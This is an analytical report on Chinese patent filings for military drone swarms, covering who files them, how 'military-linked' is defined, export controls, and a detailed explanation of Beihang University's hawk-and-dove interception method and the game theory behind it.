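Some applicants are part of the PLA, such as its universities and research academies. Others are state-owned companies that build its aircraft, missiles and electronics, or civilian universities that do defence research alongside ordinary science. The Wall Street Journal's total of 930 combines all these groups, while the CASI survey separates them but only runs to March 2023.

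Stewart found 155 applicants behind the 270 unique filings. The PLA accounted for 10% of filings, defence-aligned bodies for 56% and other applicants for 34%. The PLA and defence-aligned shares add up to 66%, but Stewart attributes only 160 filings (59%) to the two groups together. The percentages may use a different base, such as counting a joint filing once for each applicant. On either figure, most filings came from organisations that have defence ties but are not part of the PLA.

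| Leading applicants in the CASI survey | Filings | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian University | 19 | Civilian university specialising in electronics |
| Beihang University | 15 | Civilian university, one of the "Seven Sons" |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 11 | Civilian university, one of the "Seven Sons" |
| National University of Defense Technology | 10 | PLA university |
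| Yifei | 10 | Company, no defence tie found |

These five account for 65 filings, about a quarter of the total. The other 150 applicants average fewer than 1.5 filings each, so many of them filed only once, and a single filing is weak evidence of a sustained research programme.

### PLA bodies and state companies

Almost all the PLA filings came from bodies that Stewart assigns to the army rather than the air force, navy or rocket force. This is weak evidence that the army will operate China's swarms, because Stewart's army category appears to include bodies that serve the whole PLA. If the PLA's 10% means about 27 filings, those assigned to the army must include the 10 from the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission and serves the whole PLA. Stewart also assigns the Academy of Military Sciences to the army. The *China Defence Universities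 Tracker*, a database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, describes the academy as coordinating military science "for the whole military".

A laboratory's inventions may also be used by a different service from the one that runs it. The air force could buy swarms from a state aircraft maker, whose patents Stewart would count as defence-aligned. There is also no obvious operator to check the filings against. A later study by Stewart and John Chen, quoted in the Washington Times (2025), found no public evidence that any Chinese swarm prototype had become fully operational in the PLA's line units.

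ASPI's database covers 12 state defence conglomerates, including the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which makes military aircraft, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military electronics. CETC also develops drone swarms and, according to Hosford, now claims that one person can control 96 of its drones.

The conglomerates' patents are hard to count because the companies have hundreds if not thousands of subsidiaries, which nobody has publicly catalogued, according to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025). Names don't always reveal these ties. Kharon's *Understanding Ties Between China's Research Institutions and the PLA* gives the example of CETC's 48th Research Institute, which also calls itself the Changsha Semiconductor Process Equipment Research Institute. An analyst who sorted applicants by name alone could easily mistake it for a civilian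 institute. Some of the 34% of filings from "others" may therefore have defence ties that Stewart could not see.

### The Seven Sons of National Defence

Beihang and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics are two of the universities called the Seven Sons of National Defence. The others are Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises all seven and also oversees the defence industry through its State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND).

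The seven universities are not PLA academies, but Joske (2019) argues in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that they are better described as "defence universities" than as "civilian universities". About half of their research spending goes to defence, and at Beihang the share is roughly 60%. Each year more than 10,000 of their graduates, just under 30% of those who find jobs, join the defence research sector. All seven hold the clearance needed for research on top-secret weapons. Northwestern Polytechnical University's defence laboratory for drones has received over 420 million yuan since 2001. Most of these figures date from 2016 to 2018, so the shares may have changed.

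eWeek's *China’s Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs* cites the Wall Street Journal for the idea that the Seven Sons are behind the surge in military patents. But the newspaper did not count only universities, and in Stewart's older data the leading filer was Xidian, which is not one of the seven, and the two Sons among the top five held only 26 of the 270 filings.

The Chinese government openly supports defence research at universities. Joske quotes the agency that protects classified information at universities as saying that defence technology research "requires the participation of universities". According to the agency, defence companies handle large projects, specialised institutes develop key components, and universities work at the frontier of the technology. This support is part of military-civil fusion, a policy that President Xi Jinping has made a national strategy.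 A 2018 policy document on China's leading universities calls for a "two-way transfer" of military and civilian achievements, so the official aim includes civilian benefits as well as better weapons.

Many other governments use universities and private companies to strengthen their armed forces. Joske cites the scholar Lorand Laskai's view that China's version is more far-reaching and ambitious than the American one.

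### How the Australian tracker rates risk

ASPI launched its tracker in 2019 with funding from the US State Department. Its analysts rate nearly every institution as low, medium, high or very high risk, depending on how close it is to China's military and security agencies. They consider the number of defence laboratories and research topics, the supervising agency, partnerships with defence companies, and any known espionage or other misconduct.

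For example, ASPI's *Harbin Institute of Technology*, a profile of one of the Seven Sons, gives the university the top rating partly because of its top-secret clearance, ten major defence laboratories, place on several sanctions lists and links to economic espionage.

In 2019 ASPI rated 92 institutions, including Beihang, as very high risk. They comprised 52 PLA institutions, 20 civilian universities, the 12 conglomerates and 8 security or intelligence institutions. The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities* described all 92 as universities.

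The ratings are meant to help foreign universities and companies judge whether a partnership could help the PLA, and ASPI stresses that they are not a blacklist. They are less suitable for deciding which patents are military. For example, ASPI rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China Seas, but those links have little to do with whether its engineers work on weapons.

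The measures behind the ratings can also change even if a university's research stays the same. Harbin Institute of Technology's official defence disciplines fell from 47 to 10 because the government replaced the old categories and capped the number at each university, although the university cut none of the 47 fields. ASPI has also raised its assessments as universities have grown closer to defence companies, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*. Applying today's ratings to old filings could therefore label some as military-linked because of partnerships that began later.

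### Duan Haibin's group at Beihang

The hawk-and-dove method comes from Duan Haibin's group at Beihang. Duan heads the Bio-Inspired Autonomous Flight Systems Research Group and is vice director of a state laboratory for virtual reality, according to Beihang University's *Research Field*. His interests include bio-inspired intelligence and the autonomous control of drone swarms. His page lists a 2014 award from the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars and several state talent programmes, all civilian.

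Other bird-inspired work in Duan's school also has civilian funders. Project pages for Beihang researcher Sun Yongbin list the National Natural Science Foundation of China as the funder of a project on eagle-inspired control of drones with robotic arms, and Beijing's city science foundation as the funder of one on drones that grasp objects together in the way eagles hunt. Sun also has a grant from the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics for bird-inspired aerial refuelling, a technique that mainly air forces use, and has worked on swarms in "adversarial environments". Civilian funding therefore doesn't guarantee a civilian purpose. These pages list no military funder, but that proves little, because a classified contract would be unlikely to appear on a public homepage.

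Some of Duan's co-authors work for the PLA or its suppliers. *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field, with Duan as last author. Its lead author, He Ming, gives an email address at the PLA's Army Engineering University. The review includes a table of seven US military swarm projects, with the latest test of each one that had been tested. Beihang University also shares ownership of an earlier hawk-and-dove filing, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), with two others whom the patent database Patsnap does not name.

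Duan has also written papers with Fan Yanming of AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, which designs fighters. One from 2022 used wolf packs as a model for surrounding a target. Another, *Phase Transition Control of UAV Swarm Based on Bird-inspired Self-propelled Mechanism* (Duan, You and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulated swarm that switches between two stable patterns of movement. Fan, but not Duan, co-wrote a third paper from Duan's school, *Swarm Maneuver Decision Method Based on Learning-Aided Evolutionary Pigeon-Inspired Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which simulates air combat between swarms.

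The 2024 review had proposed this kind of switching as a way to control swarms. About a year later, the idea Duan had discussed with an army researcher appeared in a joint paper with an aircraft maker. Duan may simply have brought it from one project to the next, but either way both the army university and AVIC had direct access to the group's work. Joint papers are much better evidence of that access than a university's overall rating, but they don't show that AVIC has put any of these methods into an aircraft.

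### What counts as military-linked

A filing's purpose may not match the type of institution that submitted it. Beihang is a civilian university, but its 2021 filing describes a method for drones in combat. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents animal-inspired swarms as useful for disaster response, environmental monitoring and deliveries, although He Ming works at a PLA university. The abstract of the 2024 review lists disaster relief alongside reconnaissance and counter-terrorism.

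The same algorithm can also serve both purposes. Duan developed a search method modelled on how pigeons navigate. His group has used it to assign cargo deliveries to drones, and Sun and colleagues used a version of it to choose manoeuvres in air combat.

Beihang also does a good deal of civilian work. The Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* reports that in 2017 it joined a national deep learning laboratory led by the internet company Baidu. If Beihang's 15 swarm filings in the CASI survey were split in the same proportion as its research budget, about nine would be defence work and six would be civilian. The military share may well be higher for drone swarms than for the university as a whole, but a count by institution includes all 15 filings, whether military or civilian.

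The strictest definition would include only the PLA's own filings, which would reduce Stewart's 160 to about 27. If the newspaper's 930 filings had the same mix of applicants, about 140 would come from the PLA. That would be more than twice the roughly 60 filings from all applicants in the United States, so China would still lead, but by a small fraction of the reported margin.

A looser definition could include many more universities. By 2019, SASTIND and its predecessor had signed agreements to help develop 61 universities that belong to other agencies, including Tsinghua and Peking, and more than 150 universities held some level of clearance for classified weapons work. *Key technologies for autonomous cooperation of unmanned swarm systems in complex environments*, by Xiang, Dong and colleagues, has co-authors from Beihang, Tsinghua and the National University of Defense Technology. It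 would be reasonable to call a patent from that team military-linked, but it is much less clear that SASTIND's agreement with Tsinghua makes every drone patent from the university military-linked.

### US export restrictions

Beihang and the National University of Defense Technology are both on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that exporters generally may not supply with American technology without a licence. *Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (BUAA)*, an online copy of US screening data, also lists the names of Beihang branch institutes in places such as Hefei, Ningbo and Hangzhou. A search for all of Beihang's patents would need to include those names.

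When the department listed Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, it adopted a policy of normally refusing licences for exports to the university. In 2023 it extended the controls to some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Exporters also need a licence to send certain goods to an unlisted university if they know it will put them to military use.

AVIC, CETC and several other conglomerates are on the Pentagon's June 2026 list of "Chinese military companies". The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon can buy and is not an export ban. Taiwan prohibited academic exchanges with the Seven Sons in March 2025.

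The American controls do not stop listed universities from publishing, filing patents or working with foreign researchers. Strider (2025), which sells research on such ties, counted nearly 400 papers since 2020 that researchers at British organisations wrote with the National University of Defense Technology's researchers. Swarm simulations may also need little equipment that the controls could block. Beihang's 2021 filing reports a simulation in MATLAB, an American program, on a computer with an Intel i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory.

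## What problems do the filings try to solve?

The military-linked filings in the CASI survey mostly concern how drones agree on what to do and reach a place safely. Stewart sorted the 160 filings from the PLA and defence-aligned bodies by purpose and classified only two as offensive.

| Purpose | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Command and coordination | 72 | 45% |
| Navigation | 29 | 18% |
| Defence | 12 | 8% |
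| Target tracking | 12 | 8% |
| Reconnaissance | 11 | 7% |
| Support | 8 | 5% |
| Degraded conditions | 7 | 4% |
| Encryption | 7 | 4% |
| Offence | 2 | 1% |

These totals come from a chart in the survey. Some of the survey's tables give other totals, so small differences between the categories mean little.

The two offence filings are not evidence that the PLA has little interest in attacking with swarms. The nine totals add up to 160, so each filing apparently has only one label. An application on dividing ground targets among armed drones could be counted under command and coordination, even if its inventors had an attack in mind. Methods for particular kinds of strike may also be among China's secret patents. The 72 filings on command and coordination are more informative, because they show how much of the work goes into a problem that every mission shares.

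### Dividing tasks, planning routes and stopping other swarms

A basic coordination problem is task allocation, or deciding which drone does what. *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster ground task collaborative planning method*, a granted Chinese patent, covers a method that first assesses where the drones are relative to the ground targets, then assigns drones to targets by calculating what each assignment would gain. Finally, it plans each drone's flight as a Dubins path, the shortest route for a vehicle with a minimum turning radius.

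Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, a Chinese review of work on combat between swarms, give a general formula for such calculations. The planner looks for the assignment that maximises

J = ω₁ΣVⱼ − ω₂ΣTᵢ

where Vⱼ is the expected gain from target j (its value times the chance of destroying it) and Tᵢ is the cost to drone i in distance, time and resources. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ determine how much risk the swarm accepts.

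The best choice for one drone may not be the best for the group. Suppose drone A is 4 km from site X and 5 km from site Y, while drone B is 5 km from X and 9 km from Y. If A takes its nearest site, X, then B has to fly 9 km to Y, and the total is 13 km. If A goes to Y instead, B can take X, and the total is 10 km. Fast exact methods exist for this simple case. The problem becomes much harder when tasks have to happen in a certain order, the drones carry different equipment, and some drones are lost on the way.

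Beihang University's *A Path Planning Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* (2020), one of the path-finding filings, addresses a narrow flaw in particle swarm optimisation, a search technique in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. In route planning, each candidate is a whole route made up of waypoints, and most older versions of the technique learn from the route as a whole. A route with one excellent waypoint and nine poor ones would get a bad score, so the search might lose the excellent waypoint.

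A worked example in another English version of the patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle group path planning method*, begins with the information the swarm needs, including the start and target points, the coordinates of obstacles, and possible risks from enemy radar and missiles. The inventors clearly had a military flight in mind, although they improved a general search technique.

Counter-swarm filings describe ways to stop an opponent's drones. In the Beihang application *Second-order damping aircraft attack and defense game method, equipment, medium and product*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional air defences struggle to detect a dispersed group of intelligent attackers and can be overloaded by their number. They propose meeting the attackers with a group of defending aircraft, separate from the existing air defence system.

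Each defender calculates where it could cut off its attacker before the attacker reaches the protected area. If the calculation predicts a win, the defender heads for that point. Otherwise, it adjusts its course and speed until the calculation predicts one. The inventors also account for drag and limited thrust, because many earlier studies assumed that an aircraft can change its velocity instantly.

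The defender does not need to know the attacker's strategy, but it needs to know the attacker's position and speed and the area under threat, and in combat it may lack this information. Xue and colleagues list radio interference, limited communication range and deliberate deception among the reasons a swarm has to work with incomplete information.

### Who decides in a swarm

In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre distinguishes four models of coordination, from most to least centralised, that drones can use to reach such decisions.

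Under centralised control, every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone its task. In the example above, the planner would have all four distances and could choose the 10 km solution immediately. Central planning can produce a good answer quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to collect all the data and send all the orders. A detailed plan can also fail when the situation changes, and an enemy who disables or hijacks the planner may neutralise the whole swarm.

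Hierarchical control adds squad leaders, each of which directs a few drones and takes orders from a higher-level controller. A squad leader can react to local events faster than a distant planner. But data and orders still have to travel up and down the chain, and a squad that loses its leader needs a new one.

In coordination by consensus, the drones decide among themselves by voting or by auction. Suppose A and B each bid for the two sites, and the shortest distance wins. A takes X with its bid of 4 km, and the swarm ends up with the worse solution of 13 km. An auction with more rounds could find the 10 km solution, but it would take more time and more messages. Scharre considers consensus useful when the drones have only low-bandwidth links to one another, but it doesn't work if they have no links at all.

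In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to the others without negotiating. It may respond to what they do, as birds in a flock do, or to changes they make in their surroundings, as termites do when they build. Drones that coordinate purely by watching one another send no messages that an enemy could jam. The group may find very good solutions, as ants do when they converge on the shortest route to food, but this can take many attempts. The group's behaviour is also hard to predict, which makes the swarm harder for a commander to control.

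Stewart found that consensus was the most common model in the filings and that only two used emergent coordination, the model closest to real animal groups. Many algorithms in the field are named after animals, but they don't necessarily use emergent coordination, since an algorithm with an animal's name can run on a single central computer. Consensus is a sensible compromise for inventors who expect the links between drones to be weak but not absent.

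An institute of CETC, the military electronics conglomerate, instead calls a drone swarm a combat system "driven by collective emergence", Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The institute may only mean that a group can do things that no single drone can, which is true under all four models. It also lists planning and decision-making among five capabilities for judging a swarm. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Chinese engineers have moved towards emergent coordination since Stewart's survey.

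A real swarm could also combine the models. Scharre suggests that the best swarm would use bandwidth when it was available and otherwise let the drones decide for themselves. Individual drones might react to their neighbours while a central program directed whole squads and people set the strategy. So a filing on consensus may describe only one part of the system its inventors have in mind.

### How much of the method is new

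Few of the filings introduced a new machine-learning method. Stewart found one among the 26 from the PLA and nine among the 134 from defence-aligned bodies, or about 6% of the total. The difference between the two groups isn't meaningful, since one more such filing from the PLA would have given it the higher share. She also found that most of the algorithms in the filings were already public and came from the West.

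That is normal in engineering, where everyone builds on published mathematics, some of it decades old. The American mathematician Lester Dubins published his result on shortest paths in 1957. Rufus Isaacs developed differential games in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Beihang's counter-swarm work draws on this theory of pursuit and evasion.

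Stewart's 6% figure also covers only machine learning, so it would leave out a new auction rule or a new way to replace a lost squad leader. It is good evidence that the filings don't contain many AI breakthroughs, but it doesn't measure how many new ideas they contain overall.

It can also be hard to tell a new method from an adapted one. Stewart cites a Xidian University filing on task allocation. *A Fast and Robust Algorithm with Reinforcement Learning for Large UAV Cluster* (2022), a Xidian paper with co-authors at the PLA-run Jiuquan Satellite Launch Centre, seems to describe the same work. The paper plans missions for hundreds of drones by combining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input matter most. Researchers in Montreal and Bremen introduced attention for machine translation in 2014,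 and the Xidian paper adapts an attention model to need less computation, so analysts might disagree about whether its method is new.

### Filings from 2025 and 2026

Stewart's data stop in March 2023, and no later count with the same categories seems to exist. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2025 study of PLA concepts surveyed academic papers, according to FlightGlobal, so it does not update the patent figures.

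Five more recent filings give some idea of what Chinese inventors are working on, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each subject is. Three of the five concern combat between groups of drones, whereas defence and offence together made up 14 of Stewart's 160 filings, or 9%. If that share still held, five filings drawn at random would include at least three on combat less than 1% of the time. The difference may come from the search, because a search for combat, game theory and reinforcement learning will find filings on those subjects however rare they are.

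The timing makes the five filings even less representative. CNIPA published at least four of them in May 2026, after the Wall Street Journal's count. Three of those are applications that appeared within five months of filing, so their applicants must have asked for early publication. Applications filed at the same time without such a request will not appear until the middle of 2027. The fourth is a Beihang patent that CNIPA granted unusually quickly, less than 15 months after filing. Beihang's two filings share four inventors, so they are better evidence of one team's interests than of a national trend.

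*Multi-to-multi-attack game method and device in obstacle environment* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Beihang's granted patent, describes a method for drones defending an area surrounded by obstacles. The method splits the battle into one-on-one contests and works out the situations in which the defender should win each one. It uses both differential games, which tend to give overcautious answers when there are obstacles, and reinforcement learning.

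It then matches defenders to attackers to stop as many attackers as possible. For example, if one defender can beat either of two attackers and another can beat only the first, the more capable defender should take the second. This is task allocation again, so even a filing on defence can contain a good deal of coordination. The inventors say they don't rely on learning alone because learning-based methods can be hard to interpret and may lack performance guarantees. Yan and colleagues consider both interpretability and performance guarantees critical against an opponent.

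Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Shenyang Aerospace University take nearly the opposite view in *Collaborative maneuvering decision-making method in multi-unmanned plane air combat game countermeasure*. They argue that game theory works poorly in real time when information is incomplete and the enemy's strategy changes quickly. Their method uses deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). The drones train together with information about the whole battle, but each must later decide from what it observes and what nearby drones share.

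Wu and colleagues also train a network to predict the enemy's next actions and estimate how reliable each prediction is. They say most existing methods don't explicitly model the opponent, and so react too slowly when it suddenly changes tactics. By contrast, Beihang's application on interception is meant to work without any such prediction.

Reinforcement learning is not a new interest either. Xue and colleagues submitted their review in June 2023, three months after Stewart's cut-off, and already described deep reinforcement learning as the main framework for cooperative swarm combat. Four of the six methods they compared in that area used it. Stewart's ten machine-learning filings are not a useful baseline, because she counted filings that introduced a new method, and many others may have used an existing one. Interest in swarm-against-swarm combat is older still and not limited to China.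 In 2015 Scharre reported that the US Naval Postgraduate School was working on an aerial dogfight between two swarms of 50.

The problems may have become more realistic. Xue and colleagues complained that existing models were too simple, that simulated opponents adapted poorly and that most research had not gone beyond idealised experiments. They also found that most studies used identical drones and made little allowance for breakdowns or delayed information. The recent filings address some of these complaints by adding obstacles, drag and opponents that change tactics. This looks more like progress on known weaknesses than a move to new missions.

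Another problem is testing. In *Parallel simulation engine and method for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle cluster*, Kuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Hefei, note that real flight tests are expensive and risky, and that existing simulators become too slow with more than a thousand drones. They propose a faster simulator that splits the work between ordinary processors and graphics chips. It measures how well the drones keep formation and how often they collide.

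The simulator appears to run on Unreal Engine, American software for making video games, which the machine translation calls a "fantasy engine". The inventors mention reconnaissance, search and formation flight but not air combat, and Stewart would probably have classified the filing as support. Such a simulator would let researchers test far larger groups than the five hawks and five doves in Beihang's experiment, but the results would depend on how accurately it reproduced the drones, their sensors and their surroundings.

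The clearest novelty since Stewart's survey is the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Unmanned plane cluster collaborative task planning method and system* describes a system that uses one to plan a swarm's tasks. The system searches a knowledge base on drone combat for relevant passages and takes feedback from the environment into account. Stewart's search ended less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, so she is unlikely to have found many filings like it.

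## How does the hawk-and-dove method work, and what did its test show?

The Wall Street Journal's leading example is a method for defending against a swarm. The doves are attacking drones that try to reach a target, and the hawks are defending drones that try to stop them. In the simulation the newspaper described, five hawks destroyed all five doves in 5.3 seconds. Stewart would probably have put the filing in her defence category, which held 12 of the 160 military-linked filings in the CASI survey.

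CNIPA granted the patent in April 2024. No published account of the article seems to give the patent's number, so the only way to link it to a research paper is to compare what they describe. The most likely match is *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense*, which Ruan, Sun and two colleagues, with Duan Haibin listed last, published in an engineering journal in December 2023. Its hawks defend and its pigeons attack, and it uses a detailed model of flight, the feature that an outside expert noticed in the Beihang work. But the abstract doesn't mention five drones a side or 5.3 seconds, so the match is likely but not certain.

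English titles don't reliably identify which method is meant. The Chinese word 鹰 can mean a hawk or an eagle, and 鸽 can mean a pigeon or a dove, so "hawk-dove", "hawk-pigeon" and "eagle-pigeon" can all translate the same two characters. Duan's group has also used this pair of birds for several different methods since at least 2021.

If the paper and the patent describe the same invention, Beihang presumably applied for the patent before the paper came out, since the paper would otherwise have counted as prior art. The method would then have been more than two years old when Chin's article appeared. BGR wrote that Beihang "first patented" the method in April 2024, but that is the grant date.

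### How the hawks defend their target

Engineers call this kind of contest a target-attacker-defender game. The attackers win if they reach the target, and the defenders win if they catch the attackers first.

Ruan and colleagues based the defenders' tactics on hunting hawks. A hawk that meets a flock has to choose one bird and catch it, just as a defending drone has to choose an attacker and reach it in time. They based the attackers' movement on homing pigeons, which fly as a group towards their loft, and put the target in the loft's place. The researchers turned these behaviours into equations, which a drone can follow without any information about birds.

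Each drone makes its own decisions, which Ruan and colleagues present as a way to handle large swarms. But unless the hawks follow a shared rule or exchange information, two may choose the same dove and leave another free.

Whether a hawk can win depends on time. Suppose a dove is 600 metres from the target and flies straight at it at 30 metres per second, arriving in 20 seconds. A hawk with the same speed that starts 450 metres from the target could get there in 15 seconds, so it has time to get in the dove's way. A hawk that starts 750 metres away would need 25 seconds. It can't cut the dove off earlier on the route either, because at equal speeds, if it could reach any point on the route before the dove, it could also reach the target first.

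Repeating this calculation for every possible starting point produces a map with one region from which the hawk can win and another from which the dove gets through. Ruan and colleagues call the hawk's region the "victory zone". They draw it with isochrones, which are lines joining points with the same interception time.

The map becomes more complicated when the drones behave like aircraft. Ruan and colleagues model each drone with six degrees of freedom, meaning that it can move along three axes and rotate about three, rather than as a point that can change its velocity instantly. An aeroplane usually has to bank before it can turn, and that takes time. If the hawk that starts 450 metres from the target is facing the wrong way and takes six seconds to turn round, it loses its five-second lead and the dove gets through.

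Ruan and colleagues also developed a converter that turns commands for the simple point model into commands for the detailed one. Engineers could use it to test tactics designed for the point model, whatever animal inspired them, on something closer to a real aircraft. The team expects the converter to be widely useful, and it may well interest other engineers more than the hawk-and-dove method does.

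### The hawks and doves of biology

Despite its similar name, the hawk-and-dove method is different from the hawk-dove game, a well-known model in evolutionary biology that grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. In that game, hawks and doves are two ways of behaving within one species, not predator and prey. When two animals want the same food, a hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks.

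Suppose the food is worth 4 points and an animal that loses a fight loses 10 points. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 2 each on average. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, for an average of minus 3. A lone hawk does well among doves, but in a population of hawks it is better to be a dove. The two behaviours do equally well when 40% of the animals are hawks. Each then averages 1.2 points per meeting, so neither drives out the other.

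Beihang's drones are on opposing teams, and a dove can't improve its position by behaving like a hawk. The two sides' interests also differ from those in the biological game, where two hawks can both end up worse off. The drone contest is zero-sum, at least if all that matters is how many attackers get through, meaning that when a defender destroys an attacker, one side gains what the other loses.

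### An earlier game with 50 drones a side

Duan's group described a different method in an application that CNIPA published as CN112269396A in January 2021, a year before the newspaper's count begins. In Beihang University's worked example, a red team of 50 drones protects a base against a blue team of 50. The program sets up the battlefield and moves the drones. It then fills in a payoff matrix, a table of how well each side does under every combination of tactics, and calculates how often each side should use each tactic.

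A small game with invented numbers shows why a team would want to vary its tactics. Blue can attack from the north or the south, and Red can guard either side. The table shows how many of Blue's 50 attackers Red stops.

| | Blue attacks from the north | Blue attacks from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Red guards the north | 40 | 10 |
| Red guards the south | 20 | 30 |

If Red always guards the north, Blue will learn to attack from the south, and Red will stop only 10. If Red always guards the south, Blue will learn to attack from the north, and Red will stop 20. Red can do better by choosing at random, guarding the north a quarter of the time and the south three quarters. It then stops an average of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 against a northern attack and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 against a southern one. Knowing these odds doesn't help Blue unless it can also predict each choice.

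Blue's safest plan is to attack from each side half the time, which holds Red to an average of 25 whatever Red does. Red guards the north less often because doing so can lead to its worst result as well as its best.

A plan that sets odds for each option is called a mixed strategy. The odds depend on accurate estimates of the payoffs. If Red would stop 25 attackers in the north instead of the 40 listed in the payoff table, the right odds change, and a program using that table would get them wrong even if it made no calculation errors.

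In their abstract, Ruan and colleagues rely on interception times and mention neither a payoff matrix nor mixed strategies. This difference, the earlier date, and the much larger teams all suggest that CN112269396A is not the patent in Chin's article.

### The birds change sides

Other work from the group is just as easy to mistake for the April 2024 patent. Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster confrontation control method* (2021), which CNIPA published that May, also concerns combat between swarms but is inspired only by pigeon flocks. Its stated advantages are faster and more accurate solutions.

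In *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making*, He, Huo and colleagues (2022) simulated two opposing teams of combat drones whose roles depend on the situation. The attackers decide as hunting hawks do, and the defenders decide as pigeons do when they face a predator. In the 2023 paper, the hawks defend and the pigeons attack. Duan is an author of both papers. Either assignment makes sense, since a hawk is a reasonable model for any drone that chases another, so the bird's name doesn't show whether a drone is attacking or defending.

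Lead author He Hangxuan and three co-authors believed they were the first to study combat decisions from a predator-prey perspective, although two of the four were also inventors on the January 2021 application, which already used hawks and pigeons. They may have meant that their particular equations of motion were new.

Tong, Duan and Wei published *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* in May 2024, a month after the grant. Their hawks and pigeons play a differential game, in which both sides adjust their movements continuously instead of choosing from a short list of tactics. Tong and colleagues prove that the game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The mixed strategies in the small game above also form a saddle point, because Red can't raise the average above 25 and Blue can't lower it. The researchers also divide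 the drones into groups, so that a large battle becomes several smaller ones.

Their funders, a national AI programme and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, were civilian. Duan's second affiliation on the paper is Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which also appears on the 2023 paper.

### What 5.3 seconds measures

A time in seconds is a poor measure of performance on its own, because it depends heavily on where the drones start and how fast they fly. The table shows how much distance a hawk could close in 5.3 seconds under three sets of invented speeds.

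| Assumed chase | Closing speed | Distance closed in 5.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at 20 m/s | 40 m/s | 212 m |
| Head-on, both at 50 m/s | 100 m/s | 530 m |
| From behind, hawk at 25 m/s and dove at 20 m/s | 5 m/s | 26.5 m |

If the drones in the top row started 424 metres apart, the same hawks using the same tactics would take 10.6 seconds. A researcher could halve or double the time by changing only the starting distance.

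The catch time also depends on what counts as a kill. Simulations of this kind usually count an attacker as caught once a defender comes within a certain distance. In the chase from behind, the hawk needs 5.3 seconds to touch the dove but only 3.3 to come within 10 metres. A real defender at that distance would still have to hit the dove with something, and it might miss.

The five-against-five test is also weak evidence of how the method would perform in a larger battle. If each hawk chases a different dove, the chases run at the same time, and the battle lasts only as long as the slowest one. A hundred hawks could eliminate a hundred doves in the same 5.3 seconds if the starting distances were similar. The hard part would be getting all the hawks to choose different doves, and a battle with five on each side does little to test that.

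Whether 5.3 seconds was fast enough to protect the target depends on how long the doves needed to reach it. A dove flying at 20 metres per second covers 106 metres in 5.3 seconds. At that speed, the hawks would have had 0.2 seconds to spare if the doves started 110 metres from the target, and about 45 seconds if they started a kilometre away.

The comparisons in the 2023 paper are more useful than a single timing result. Ruan and colleagues tested their method against leading methods for the same game in different scenarios, and report that it did better on win rate, number of captures and activity time. A win rate covers many battles, so it can't come from one lucky arrangement of the drones. But the same team programmed both the hawks and the doves. A real attacker would try to learn how the hawks choose their prey and exploit it, perhaps with a decoy.

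Beihang's hawks destroyed all five doves, but a 100% kill rate is not unusual in this field. In a May 2026 paper, a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, reported the same rate for a simulated swarm that keeps hunting after an enemy has jammed its radios and blinded its cameras. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) told readers to treat the team's figure with heavy scepticism.

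### Whether the drones learned anything

Ruan and colleagues seem to have studied how the birds behave and written the rules themselves. They write in their abstract that they proposed the defenders' tactics and formulated the attackers' motion. The abstract doesn't mention training in the machine-learning sense, in which a program adjusts its own settings in response to data or to the results of its actions. The Wall Street Journal's headline nevertheless refers to China training its weapons, and BGR wrote of "hawk-trained" drones.

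Other researchers do train drones for the same task. The patent filing *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster target defense method based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a method that begins with a training phase, in which the defenders learn from the results of many simulated games. They therefore don't need rules based on how hawks behave.

The PLA itself is involved in some of this work. *Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to groups of drones that chase one another. It comes from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, a civilian university in Beijing and a numbered military unit in Shijiazhuang.

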